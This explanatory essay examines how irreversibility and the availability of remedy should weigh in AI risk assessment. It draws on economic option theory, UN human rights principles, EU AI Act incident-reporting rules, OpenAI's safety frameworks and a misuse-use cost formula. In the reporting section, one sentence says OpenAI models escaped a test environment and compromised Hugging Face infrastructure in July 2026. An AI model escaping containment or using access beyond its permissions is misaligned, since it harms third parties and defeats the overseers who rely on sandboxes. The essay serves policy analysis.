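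The developer's choice depends heavily on this assumption. If outside researchers will discover the capability anyway, the developer can withhold the model for one period and publish it in the second if the news is good. That plan is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, more than any plan in the table. If only real use reveals the capability, the developer learns nothing by withholding the model, and withholding is worth 0. Hosting is then better because it produces the news, although it exposes people to the harm in the meantime.

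Epstein (1980) gave a general condition for whether the prospect of better information calls for more or less caution today. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) restates it for the consumption of a product that may turn out to be harmful. Let V(c, p) be the highest expected future welfare after consumption c today, if later beliefs about the damage are p. The derivative of V with respect to c measures how a little more consumption today changes that welfare. The prospect of better information leaves the average belief unchanged but spreads the possible beliefs out, towards near-certainty of danger or near-certainty of safety. If the derivative is concave in beliefs, this spread lowers its average, so extra consumption today is worth less and the decision-maker consumes less. If the derivative is convex, the decision-maker consumes more.

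This condition is exact but hard to use, because nobody can tell by inspection whether the derivative is concave. Gollier and colleagues worked out the answer for damage that depends on accumulated consumption, as with asbestos exposure or carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Their model has two opposing effects. A society that expects to learn can postpone sacrifices until it knows which are necessary, so it has a reason to consume more now. But because it plans to adjust its behaviour to what it learns, its future is more variable, and it may want to consume less now to prepare.

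The second effect outweighs the first only if the decision-maker's prudence exceeds twice their absolute risk aversion. If v is the utility of consumption, absolute risk aversion is −v″/v′ and measures dislike of risk. Prudence is −v‴/v″ and measures how strongly uncertainty about future income motivates someone to save. In a common family of utility functions with parameter γ, risk aversion at consumption x is γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x, so the condition holds when γ is below 1. With γ = 0.5, prudence is 1.5/x, which is above the threshold of 1/x (twice risk aversion), so the prospect of learning is a reason for more caution today. With γ = 2, prudence is 3/x, which is below the threshold of 4/x, so it is a reason for less.

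Gollier and colleagues call these conditions "quite restrictive but plausible". They also found that the analysis is basically the same with or without an irreversibility constraint, which in their model prevents society from removing past emissions. This fits the view that irreversibility has no weight of its own, since the result depends on attitudes to risk in both versions. But this is only one model, and the constraint covers only one kind of irreversibility.

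In *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* (2003), Gollier and Treich try to identify when precaution is efficient, and bring option value and precaution closer together. In their overview, *Precautionary principle*, they list three effects that may support early action: irreversibility, the precautionary effect just described, and ambiguity aversion (a dislike of acting when the probabilities are unknown). They also warn that interested parties can exploit a lack of evidence, for example to justify protectionism.

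It also matters who will make the later decision. *Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle* presents a two-period model in which precaution applies more often when research is better at reducing uncertainty and when the same decision-maker acts in both periods. The developer in the example needs similar continuity, because hosting the model is worth −8 rather than 2.4 if new owners or commercial pressure would keep it online after bad news.

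### Precautions can be irreversible too

Lawmakers had to act before economists had settled these conditions, and many adopted the precautionary principle. Under its best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against "serious or irreversible damage". Because of the "or", a literal reading includes damage that is irreversible but not serious, which would give irreversibility a weight of its own. The French law of 1995, as Gollier and colleagues translate it, instead requires a risk of "large and irreversible damages" and limits the response to measures at an acceptable cost.

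Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposes a narrower rule based on option theory, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should buy an option to prevent it later. Similarly, an investor might buy land with gold deposits that are too expensive to mine today, to keep the choice of mining them if costs fall. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes what the regulator gives up, which need not be money, as a premium for freezing the status quo while new information comes in. For the developer who hosts a model, the premium is the 2 it gives up each period.

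The rule also allows a regulator to refuse to buy an option, since an option is worth buying only when its premium is lower than the expected loss it avoids. A regulator who would pay any premium to avoid an irreversible harm is no longer following option theory. Sunstein has a separate principle for catastrophes, which calls for special precautions against worst cases, so his irreversibility principle does not have to justify those precautions too.

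Sunstein objects to a simple rule against irreversible loss because precautions also cause such losses. In one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. In his example, regulators delay an oil project in Alaska for five years, and people go without the oil they would have used in those years. A rule that forbade every irreversible loss would therefore forbid both the drilling and the delay.

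The objection has more force when a precaution uses up resources that nobody can recover. In climate policy, the OECD identifies two irreversibilities, the warming and the unrecoverable cost of acting against it. A government that closes power stations early cannot get the investment back if it later learns that the damage is small, but if it waits and learns that the damage is large, it cannot quickly remove the greenhouse gas emitted in the meantime.

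Suppose that, in the hosting example, withdrawing the model forces hospitals and firms that rely on it to spend an unrecoverable 20 on replacing it. The developer withdraws the model with probability 0.2, so this cost lowers the plan's expected value by 4, from 2.4 to −1.6. Hosting is still better than publishing but is now worse than never releasing the model. The comparison includes irreversible losses on both sides and counts each one once, at its expected size.

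Any rule about irreversible harm also needs a definition of the term. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses in writing about sustainable development and precaution. For each sense, he asks what kinds of thing it applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly a value judgement. Milk stirred into coffee does not separate again, regardless of anyone's values. A doctor who calls nerve damage irreversible usually means that no treatment will restore the function. A planner may call a motorway irreversible because removing it would cost too much, which depends on what people are willing to pay. A definition of irreversible harm that refers to an acceptable cost likewise includes a value judgement.

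Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed 91 articles that made substantial use of these terms and found that 74.7% gave no explicit definition. They identified two main uses. A change is categorically irreversible if it can never be reversed, as with extinction. It is relatively irreversible if it can't be reversed within some period that matters to people, though it may be reversible later.

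In the relative sense, irreversibility describes how long a harm lasts. If an ecosystem is irreversibly damaged on a scale of 100 years, it will stay damaged for at least 100 years, so scoring duration and irreversibility separately would count the same fact twice.

### The probability of non-recovery

For the largest harms, assessors can treat irreversibility as a probability. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define three permanent outcomes that could follow a civilisation-wide catastrophe: human extinction, the permanent loss of the capacity needed for a viable civilisation, and the permanent loss of meaningful human influence over the future. If *p* is the probability of such a catastrophe, and *I* is the probability of at least one of these outcomes given a catastrophe, the risk of a catastrophe with a permanent outcome is *p* × *I*. They call *I* "irreversibility"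 but stress that it is a conditional probability, not a physical property of the damage.

Irreversibility enters the calculation of expected loss as I, the probability that humanity does not recover from a catastrophe. The expected loss from catastrophes is p × [(1 − I) × R + I × N], where p is the probability of a catastrophe, R is the loss if humanity recovers, and N is the much larger loss if it does not. Governments can lower p by preventing catastrophes, or lower I by preparing for recovery, for example with independent communications and fallback supplies.

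The probability of non-recovery, I, is a misleading target on its own because it can rise while the total risk falls. Suppose 100 of 1,000 equally likely futures contain a catastrophe, and humanity fails to recover in 10 of those 100, so I is 10%. A new safeguard then prevents 70 of the recoverable catastrophes and 2 of the permanent ones. Of the 28 catastrophes that remain, 8 are permanent, so I rises to about 29%. Yet there are 2 fewer permanent catastrophes and 72 fewer catastrophes in total. A planner who judged the safeguard by I alone would reject it, even though it makes none of the 1,000 futures worse.

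It is also a mistake to judge an intervention only by recoverability. If better recovery plans lower I from 10% to 8%, but people take more risks because they trust those plans and catastrophes rise from 100 to 150, permanent outcomes increase from 10 to 12. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore argue that comparisons of interventions must consider the joint risk, p × I, and not only recoverability.

The product p × I also leaves out permanent outcomes that involve no catastrophe. For example, people might gradually hand decisions over to AI systems until they could no longer take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for such cases, so a low p × I does not by itself make the total risk low.

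They give no figures for p or I, and estimating I would be especially hard. Past disasters offer limited guidance, since humanity has survived all of them. Even a society that had failed to recover for fifty years might recover in the sixtieth. To claim that a loss is permanent, an assessor has to explain why every realistic way of recovering would remain impossible.

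## Irreversibility as the absence of remedy

On the third view, an irreversible harm deserves special treatment only if it is also irremediable, meaning that nothing can fully make up for it. The fake intimate image qualifies, but the missed concert does not if a payment fully compensates the person who missed it.

Adding up losses can hide this difference, because enough missed concerts come to the same total as one ruined reputation. A ticket company could still compensate every concertgoer in full, leaving none of them worse off, but nobody can do the same for the person in the picture.

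A less obvious result of the view is that the two people who had the same ten years of hardship suffered equally severe harms. The official could have helped one of them during those years, but that chance has passed. Money can now make up for the lost years either for both of them or for neither, and if for neither, both harms are irremediable.

### Remedy in human rights standards

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, contain the best-known statement of this view. They tell companies to judge the severity of an effect on people's rights by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale is how grave the effect is, and scope is how many people it reaches. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), by the UN human rights office, explains irremediability as any limit on restoring victims to a situation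 at least equivalent to their earlier one. Since an equivalent situation is enough, compensation can count as a remedy, as well as restoration. An effect can be severe because of its scale, scope or irremediability alone.

The list omits duration, which weakens the charge of double counting. If a company rates scale only by a harm's intensity, irremediability may be the only part of its assessment that reflects permanence. A company would count permanence twice if its rating of scale already included how long the harm lasts.

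Under the principles, the possibility of remedy also affects what a company should do first. If it can't deal with everything at once, it should start with the most severe effects or those "where delayed response would make them irremediable". Suppose a company learns that its software has underpaid 10,000 benefit claimants by £20 each, and that someone has used its image generator to make a fake nude picture of a colleague. It has the staff to deal with only one problem this week. The claimants can receive their £200,000 next week, with interest. The picture has not yet spread, and the chance of containing it is 80% today but 10% in a week. The company should deal with the picture first, even if it thinks the underpayment is the larger harm.

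Someone who cares only about expected loss would choose the same order, because a week's delay would barely harm the claimants but would remove most of the colleague's chance of containment. The two views differ on whether it matters who bears a loss. When the company repays the claimants, it takes on the £200,000 loss, which still counts in a sum of losses. On the remedy view, the case needs no special priority because the claimants have been fully compensated.

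The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, applied similar ideas to AI in HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted it in November 2024. Assessors consider the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of a possible harm. An assessor who reads "reversibility" strictly will give the missed concert the worst rating on that variable, while one who follows the UN principles would ask whether a payment makes up for it.

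Assessors also have to distinguish the remedies victims are entitled to from those they actually receive. The victim of a fraud has a legal claim against the thief, but the claim is worthless if nobody can identify the thief or the money is gone. A remedy for misuse therefore often depends on a bank, a platform or a developer. The same fraud can be remedied for a customer whose bank gives refunds but not for a poorer customer whose bank does not. An assessor who counts every legal right as a remedy will underrate the poorer customer's loss.

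### Irreparable injury in court

American courts apply a similar test before they grant an injunction, an order to do or not do something. Under the traditional irreparable-injury rule, a court grants one only if damages would be an inadequate remedy. If a supplier fails to deliver a load of wheat, damages are enough because the buyer can get the same wheat elsewhere and claim the extra cost. If someone is about to fell a neighbour's 200-year-old oak, a court can forbid it because money can't replace the tree. The Supreme Court restated the rule in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), which also requires judges to weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest.

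Douglas Laycock (1990) argues in *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule* that courts recite this rule but that it does not explain their decisions. He examined more than 1,400 cases and found that judges treat damages as adequate only if the plaintiff can use them to replace the very thing lost. Few losses meet that standard, other than those of goods that trade in an open market, such as wheat. A plaintiff who wants an injunction can therefore nearly always show irreparable injury. When courts refused an injunction, Laycock found that they had other reasons, for example that the order would harm the defendant far more than it would help the plaintiff, or that it would restrict speech in advance.

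His finding is a problem for the remedy view. If courts are right about what counts as replacement, a broken wrist and the theft of family photographs are both irreparable, and the category is too broad to single out the harms that need special treatment. The decision would then depend instead on how bad the harm is and what it costs to prevent.

A defender of the view can answer that remedies fall short by different amounts. Damages leave a small gap for someone whose wrist heals well and an enormous one for someone who loses a child. This is plausible, but then the victim's remaining loss after any payment is what matters. An advocate of expected loss could accept that without giving irremediability a weight of its own.

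The rule has more force for preliminary injunctions, as Laycock accepts. The judge must act before a full trial, and the relevant injury is one that will happen before the final judgment and that the judgment can't put right, such as a demolition planned for next week but not usually a disputed debt. The UN principle on delayed responses has the same structure. In both cases, the absence of a remedy is more useful as a reason to act before all the evidence is in than as a measure of severity.

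### A two-day deadline in the EU AI Act

Irreversibility shortens a reporting deadline in the EU AI Act. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* sets out the time limits, which start when the provider becomes aware of the incident. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the same time limits for them as the EU's code of practice.

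| Incident | Must it be irreversible? | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No | No separate heading | 5 days |
| Death | No separate test | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | No | 15 days | 15 days |
| Breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | No | 15 days | 15 days |

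These limits aren't set by how irreversible the harm is. A provider has ten days to report a death, which is both irreversible and irremediable, but only two days to report a wrecked substation. The two-day limit for high-risk systems also covers any serious incident that is a "widespread infringement", meaning one that harms collective interests across several member states. This suggests that the shortest limit is for incidents that affect many people at once.

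The European Commission lists early warning and timely corrective measures among the purposes of reporting. A report can't restore a destroyed substation, but it can warn other operators that use the same system. Irreversibility is a poor trigger for such a warning, because the other operators need it just as much if the first one recovered. It is also a poor trigger for reports meant to preserve a remedy, since a report helps victims most while the disruption can still be reversed.

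The draft partly deals with this problem. If the provider can't tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible, it should file an initial report anyway. This covers many cases where outside help could still make a difference.

The draft's account of "irreversible" is broader than the ordinary meaning. Authorities should take these signs into account:

- someone has to rebuild physical infrastructure, or the disruption destroyed specialised equipment that is not readily available;
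- the disruption contaminated water, soil or air;
- nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct essential records, such as patient data or civil registries;
- a critical node, such as a rail junction or power substation, is out of action and will take years to repair or replace;
- a satellite is lost, and replacing it will typically take years.

Most of these losses are irreversible only in the relative sense that Buhr and colleagues describe, because someone can eventually repair them. A substation that returns to service after three years still counts as irreversibly disrupted. The entry on contamination has no minimum duration, so read literally, it could include smoke that disperses in an afternoon.

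### A grave outage that engineers repair

A serious outage can still fall outside the infrastructure heading. Suppose a faulty AI system that balances supply on a power grid cuts off ten million people for four days in winter. Engineers restart the grid without replacing any equipment. The disruption is serious under the draft, whose examples of serious disruption include an imminent threat to life and disruption of social and economic activity. But it shows none of the listed signs of irreversibility, so the provider does not have to report it as an infrastructure incident.

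The provider may still have to report the outage under another heading. If a hospital's backup power fails and a patient dies, the incident counts as a death, because the definition covers harm that an AI system causes indirectly. If people need hospital treatment for hypothermia, it counts as serious harm to health. An outage this large would probably cause at least one such harm, but the provider would then have ten or fifteen days to report it instead of two. If it caused none, the repaired outage would fall outside the definition.

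European cybersecurity law partly fills this gap. Under the NIS2 directive, operators of essential services must notify the authorities of incidents that cause severe operational disruption, whether or not the disruption is irreversible. The Commission's draft treats such an incident as serious under the AI Act only "provided that the disruption is irreversible". The grid operator may therefore have to report an outage caused by a faulty AI system even when the system's maker does not.

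For property and the environment, reversibility is one factor among several. Under the draft, the seriousness of property damage depends on whether the property can be restored, the economic impact, and the effect on people's livelihoods. For the environment, the draft refers to the EU's Environmental Crime Directive, which lists reversibility and duration as separate elements. The infrastructure heading could have followed the same approach, and the four-day outage would then count as serious because of its size.

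The draft also limits the provider's reporting duty to a system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a provider need not report irreversible damage caused by a saboteur who exploits the system in a way nobody could have foreseen. For general-purpose models, the code of practice lists cybersecurity breaches separately and does not require the damage to be irreversible. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI informed the European AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law required a report of this incident but may not require one for future incidents.

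### When the duty applies

The Commission's guidance does not appear to be final yet. The Commission took comments until 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a guide for companies from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, reflects changes to the law in July 2026 and still lists the guidance as a draft.

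Those changes came in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. It postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

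The Omnibus did not change the starting date of the European Union's *Article 73* itself, so an online edition gives it as 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka, however, says the duty to report begins in December 2027 or August 2028. The bank's reading makes more practical sense, because the duty applies only to high-risk systems and the rules that classify them are not yet in force.

Many older systems may never come under the reporting duty in Article 73. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect must follow them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private grid operator could therefore keep using an AI system from 2026 for years, and the system's provider would not have to report even an irreversible disruption.

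### Reversibility as a factor in classification

Reversibility also helps determine which AI uses the EU regulates strictly. Article 7 of the AI Act lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list. One factor it must consider is how far an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Under the Act, an outcome that damages people's health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible.

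This addition stops a company from arguing that an injury is acceptable because it will heal. But it also leaves the factor with little effect. The European Union's *Article 7* lets the Commission add a use only if it poses a risk to health and safety or an adverse impact on fundamental rights, so nearly every outcome that matters to the decision is irreversible by definition. The factor can't separate a fatal error in a medical device from one that makes a patient sick for two days, so other factors have to make that distinction.

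As a separate factor, the Commission considers how far existing EU law provides effective measures of redress, "with the exclusion of claims for damages". Victims who can only sue for money therefore count here as having no redress. This is stricter than the remedy view, under which money is a remedy whenever it puts the victim in an equivalent position, as it would after many small frauds. The Commission must also consider the system's likely benefits, so the absence of a remedy does not decide the classification on its own.

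The code of practice for general-purpose models gives irreversibility a similarly limited role. Its first appendix lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk: the risk is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Being "difficult or impossible to reverse" is one of six contributing characteristics, which also include speed and the potential to set off further risks. A risk can therefore be systemic even if its harms are easy to reverse.

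The appendix describes this characteristic as persistent changes that need "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate, or are permanently irreversible". The wording combines how long a change lasts with whether repairing it is difficult or impossible. It includes contamination that takes decades to clean up but appears to exclude the leaked takeover plan, whose effects do not persist. This breadth matters little when a developer is deciding which risks to study, because including one unnecessarily wastes only some assessment time.

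### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets five criteria for "Tracked Categories", the capabilities that OpenAI tests for at each covered release and prepares safeguards against. The risk from such a capability must be plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of frontier AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A risk meets the last criterion if people feel its severe harms immediately, or if those harms are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

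Because of the "or", a harm can meet this criterion even if it has a good remedy. A cyberattack that wipes out hundreds of billions of dollars in a day qualifies even if governments later compensate every victim. An untreatable disease that takes years to show symptoms also qualifies. The criterion excludes only harms that are both slow and remediable. This makes sense for a policy about safeguards before release, because a company has time to respond to such harms after they appear.

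The severity criterion excludes far more harms. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A fake intimate image does its victim irremediable harm but falls far below this level, as does a single poisoning. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover many lesser harms, so harms like these may still have safeguards.

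Three categories met OpenAI's criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Irremediability was particularly important for self-improvement, which OpenAI described as a "potentially irremediable" risk because AI capabilities could accelerate rapidly, in ways that are hard to track, and lead to severe consequences that are hard to predict. Such an acceleration could remove the chance of a later remedy even if nobody died when it happened.

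OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written later to meet Californian and European law, defines systemic risk partly by the size of the harm. The definition includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI also considers the scale and probability of harm when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework has no corresponding test for whether anyone can undo the harm. OpenAI says it will continue to use and revise the Preparedness Framework alongside this one, so the Preparedness Framework's criteria of April 2025 may have changed since.

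Death is the clearest irremediable harm, and counting deaths doesn't require anyone to judge what counts as a remedy. Assessors can agree on whether 60 people died much more easily than on whether compensation was adequate. Counting dollars is a poorer way to separate harms that can be remedied from those that can't, because a $1 billion theft that banks reverse the next morning could meet the threshold as readily as one that leaves pensioners with nothing.

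A threshold of deaths and dollars also misses other kinds of harm that cannot be remedied. Suppose attackers use a model to steal and publish the psychotherapy notes of two million people. Nobody dies, and the direct financial losses come to $300 million, so the leak falls below both figures. Yet no one can make readers forget the notes, and money is a poor substitute for privacy. OpenAI might still assess the attack, because its definition of systemic risk is not limited to these figures and large-scale cyberattacks are one of its risk categories.

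### Harms that accumulate slowly

A test that looks at single events works poorly when damage comes from many small ones. If criminals use a model in 40,000 separate frauds that each cost the victim $50,000, the total loss is $2 billion. That is twice the figure in the Frontier Governance Framework, but no single fraud comes close to that figure. The Preparedness Framework does not limit its definition of severe harm to one incident, but its threshold is hundreds of billions of dollars, far above $2 billion.

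The AI Act deals with accumulation under a different heading, breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft limits reportable breaches to significant interference on a large scale, and one of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. A pattern of such rejections across thousands of applicants is reportable, even though a single rejection would hardly seem serious. It is harder to say when the fifteen days for reporting begin, because a pattern may take months to become visible.

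Manipulation of public opinion is another harm that can build up gradually, and the policies treat it very differently. It is one of four risks that developers must assess under the code of practice, and the Frontier Governance Framework also covers it, but it is not one of the Preparedness Framework's three tracked categories. OpenAI calls its approach to the risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. Monitoring is a reasonable response while a campaign's effects are still reversible, but it offers less protection if people only recognise the damage after an election.

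Irreversibility is hardest to judge when each step can be remedied but the accumulated result cannot. Suppose fraudsters use AI to add fabricated studies to the medical literature. Editors can retract the first hundred. But after ten years, other researchers have built on thousands of them, doctors have changed their treatments, and nobody can trace all the consequences. An assessor who looks only at the newest fabrications each year will keep concluding that the harm can be remedied.

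The UN principle on delayed responses handles this better because it focuses on how waiting affects the remedy. But it can fail if the assessor looks only one year ahead. If the chance of a full clean-up starts at 100% and falls by 5 percentage points a year, another year's delay never looks decisive, yet ten such delays cut the chance to 50%. One solution is to choose a minimum chance in advance. With a minimum of 80%, the editors would have to act by the end of the fourth year.

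## The case for targeted safeguards

Misuses differ in what stops them and in how reversible they are. Refunds deal with most small frauds, and a platform can remove copies of a fake image, but neither measure helps against a poison. Advocates of targeted safeguards therefore want a separate safeguard for each harm, with the strictest reserved for irreversible harms. They see irreversibility as a reason to put more resources into distinguishing misuse from legitimate use.

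Khan and Prithula write that the detailed list of harms in HARM66+ allows "harm-specific, proportionate mitigation", with safeguards matched to each harm's severity and reversibility instead of coarse controls. In their example, a regulator of AI in education could require human oversight where students risk losing control over decisions, and transparency where AI may distort knowledge.

They assert this benefit without testing it. One could test it by having two groups of regulators write rules for the same AI system, giving only one group the taxonomy, and comparing how much misuse and how much legitimate use each set of rules stops. A targeted safeguard also works only if someone can identify the misuse that leads to a harm, and a taxonomy that describes harms doesn't show how to do that. For example, knowing that death by poisoning is irreversible doesn't help a developer recognise when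 a user is planning to poison someone.

### The Misuse Chain

Safeguards can act at each stage of the Misuse Chain. Capability restrictions come first, harm mitigation limits the damage once someone has misused a system, and responses such as punishment and compensation come last. Anderljung and Hazell kept the chain when they wrote a 2025 journal version of their paper with Moritz von Knebel.

A developer can restrict an image generator's ability to make fake intimate images by training it on data with no sexual images. A platform can reduce the harm by detecting the fakes and stopping people from sharing them. Afterwards, the developer can end the access of the person who made them, and a court can punish that person.

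Safeguards can restrict harmful capabilities without restricting AI, because many misuses also require other resources, such as chemical ingredients or, for an influence campaign, social media accounts that look authentic. A platform can make such a campaign harder by checking users' identities or charging a small fee, however good the AI-written posts are.

Responses can also be narrow enough to leave the language model unrestricted. In 2019 a student used GPT-2, an early language model, to submit 1,001 comments to a consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and officials took them seriously until the student told them where the comments came from. Partly because of this case, the US government's portal for public comments added CAPTCHAs, small puzzles that screen out automated visitors. Learning from the first case was acceptable only because officials could disregard the comments once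 they knew. It would be a terrible way to learn about a poison, because the harm could be irreversible.

In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of their paper, Anderljung and Hazell advise developers and policymakers to prefer mitigation and response where possible. Restrictions early in the chain can block whole classes of use. If a developer forbids a language model to produce any text about violence, for example, a novelist can't use it to write or analyse a violent scene.

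This preference can still make sense for irreversible harms. A response can't restore what the victim lost, but it can deter people, and it can begin before anyone is hurt because the law often punishes attempts. Mitigation can also begin before anyone is hurt, because in the Misuse Chain it starts when the misuser acts, and the harm often comes later.

### Spear phishing

A phishing message does no harm until someone delivers it and the recipient believes it. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors a message to one person and makes it appear to come from a trusted source, so that the person reveals sensitive information. This used to take hours of research and writing for each target. In 2018 researchers built SNAP_R, a program that wrote phishing tweets tailored to their recipients. It sent them much faster than a person could, and in a small experiment its tweets got a similar share of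 recipients to click as a person's did.

A developer who wants to stop a language model from writing phishing messages sees little more than the text of each request. A request for a friendly email that asks a customer to confirm their account details could come from a thief or from a marketing department. Blocking every such request would interfere with ordinary business, and a determined attacker could train another model to write the messages anyway.

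The recipient's email provider can compare the sender's address with the recipient's contacts, so it can flag a message from an address that differs by one letter from that of the recipient's accountant. It doesn't need to know whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Anderljung and Hazell think defences of this kind may be the most effective against spear phishing, and may remain effective for longer than attempts to detect AI writing.

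AI writing was difficult to detect in 2023. A classifier that OpenAI released that year correctly flagged 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. A provider that deleted every message the classifier flagged would have let through about three-quarters of AI-written phishing and deleted about one in eleven messages that people wrote.

Developers can still help the later defences without much inconvenience to honest users. They can log suspicious requests and investigate users who keep producing text suited to phishing, which is more reliable than judging a single message. They can also watermark text by making a model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern only software can detect. Attackers could remove the watermark by having another model paraphrase the text, so watermarking mostly stops the less skilled ones.

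The phishing case supports targeted safeguards even when the harm is irreversible. A stolen password might lead to a payment that is later refunded or to the publication of patients' records, and an email filter that catches the phishing message prevents both. The case doesn't extend to every misuse, because it depends on an intermediary, such as an email provider, who can block the attack. Nobody screens the air for a new poison. Even for phishing, Anderljung and Hazell leave open whether advances in AI will help attackers or defenders more.

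### Weighing misuse against use

To decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost, Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios. The result measures the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

- **Value Ratio** = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- **Targetedness Ratio** = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on the misuses caught ÷ average effect on the uses caught)

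The Value Ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use, with no safeguard in place. The first part of the Targetedness Ratio measures how well a safeguard picks out misuse. The second part measures what the safeguard does to the requests it picks out, since it might only delay some and block others.

The calculations here use this equation, not the inverted wording in the 2023 text. The equation fits the sentence just before that wording, which says the case for a safeguard is stronger the more the safeguard affects misuse without disturbing use.

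Let H be the total harm from misuse and U the total value of use. A safeguard that removes a fraction *a* of the harm and a fraction *b* of the value prevents aH of harm and loses bU of value. The Value Ratio is H/U and the Targetedness Ratio is a/b, so their product is aH/(bU), the harm prevented divided by the value lost. If the product is above 1, the safeguard is better than having none.

Suppose a model has 10,000 legitimate uses worth 1 each and one misuse that does 50,000 in harm. The Value Ratio is (1 ÷ 10,000) × (50,000 ÷ 1) = 5. A filter has a 90% chance of stopping the misuse and blocks 1% of legitimate uses. Since a blocked request is worth nothing to anyone, the filter's Targetedness Ratio is 90 ÷ 1 = 90. The product of the two ratios is 450.

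| Option | Value of use | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 10,000 | 50,000 | −40,000 |
| Filter | 9,900 | 5,000 | 4,900 |
| Withdraw the model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Withdrawing the model, with a product of 5, is much better than doing nothing. The filter is better than withdrawal because it preserves nearly all of the legitimate use and removes most of the harm. It would remain better even if it blocked almost half of legitimate use, as long as it still stopped 90% of misuse. If it still blocked 1% of legitimate use, it would need to stop only a little over 80% of misuse.

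However, 4,900 is an average. Nine times in ten the outcome is 9,900, and once in ten it is −40,100. Someone who dislikes that gamble might prefer a certain 0, especially if the bad outcome is a death.

A high ratio can also mislead. A filter that stops 10% of misuse and blocks 0.01% of use has a Targetedness Ratio of 1,000, more than ten times that of the first filter. Its net value is 9,999 − 45,000 = −35,001, far worse than withdrawing the model. The ratios show whether a safeguard is better than none, but a decision-maker choosing between safeguards has to compare their net values.

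Irreversibility increases the average harm of a misuse, which raises the Value Ratio. It leaves the Targetedness Ratio unchanged, because a harm's permanence doesn't make the misuse behind it easier or harder to recognise, but it does make recognising that misuse more valuable. In the example, improving the filter so that it stops 99% of misuse instead of 90% would prevent a further 4,500 of expected harm, so a developer could spend up to that amount on the improvement. If the misuse caused only 500 of harm, the same improvement would be worth 45. Anderljung and Hazell also conclude that very large possible harms justify higher fixed costs to design a well-targeted safeguard.

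### Matching strictness to the harm

The same arithmetic can quantify Khan and Prithula's claim. Suppose 9,500 of the model's 10,000 uses are everyday writing and 500 are chemistry. Fraudsters misuse the writing and cost banks 1,000 in refunds, while a poisoner misuses the chemistry, causing an expected harm of 50,000. The developer has a light filter that stops half of misuse and blocks 1% of legitimate use, and a strict one that stops 90% and blocks 10%.

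| Filter | Lost use | Remaining fraud | Remaining poisoning | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light everywhere | 100 | 500 | 25,000 | 25,600 |
| Strict everywhere | 1,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 6,100 |
| Strict for chemistry, light for writing | 145 | 500 | 5,000 | 5,645 |

Matching each safeguard's strictness to the severity of the harm gives the smallest loss. Compared with using the strict filter everywhere, it allows more fraud, which banks refund, but it interferes far less with ordinary writing and stops just as much poisoning.

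The advantage over the uniform strict filter is only 455, though, and it depends on the poisoner having to ask about chemistry openly. A request disguised as everyday writing would face only the light filter. If more than about 2.3% of the poisoning risk comes from disguised requests, the developer would do better to apply the strict filter to everything. Graded safeguards therefore need to distinguish reliably between kinds of request, especially when the harm is irreversible.

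### Defenders without tools

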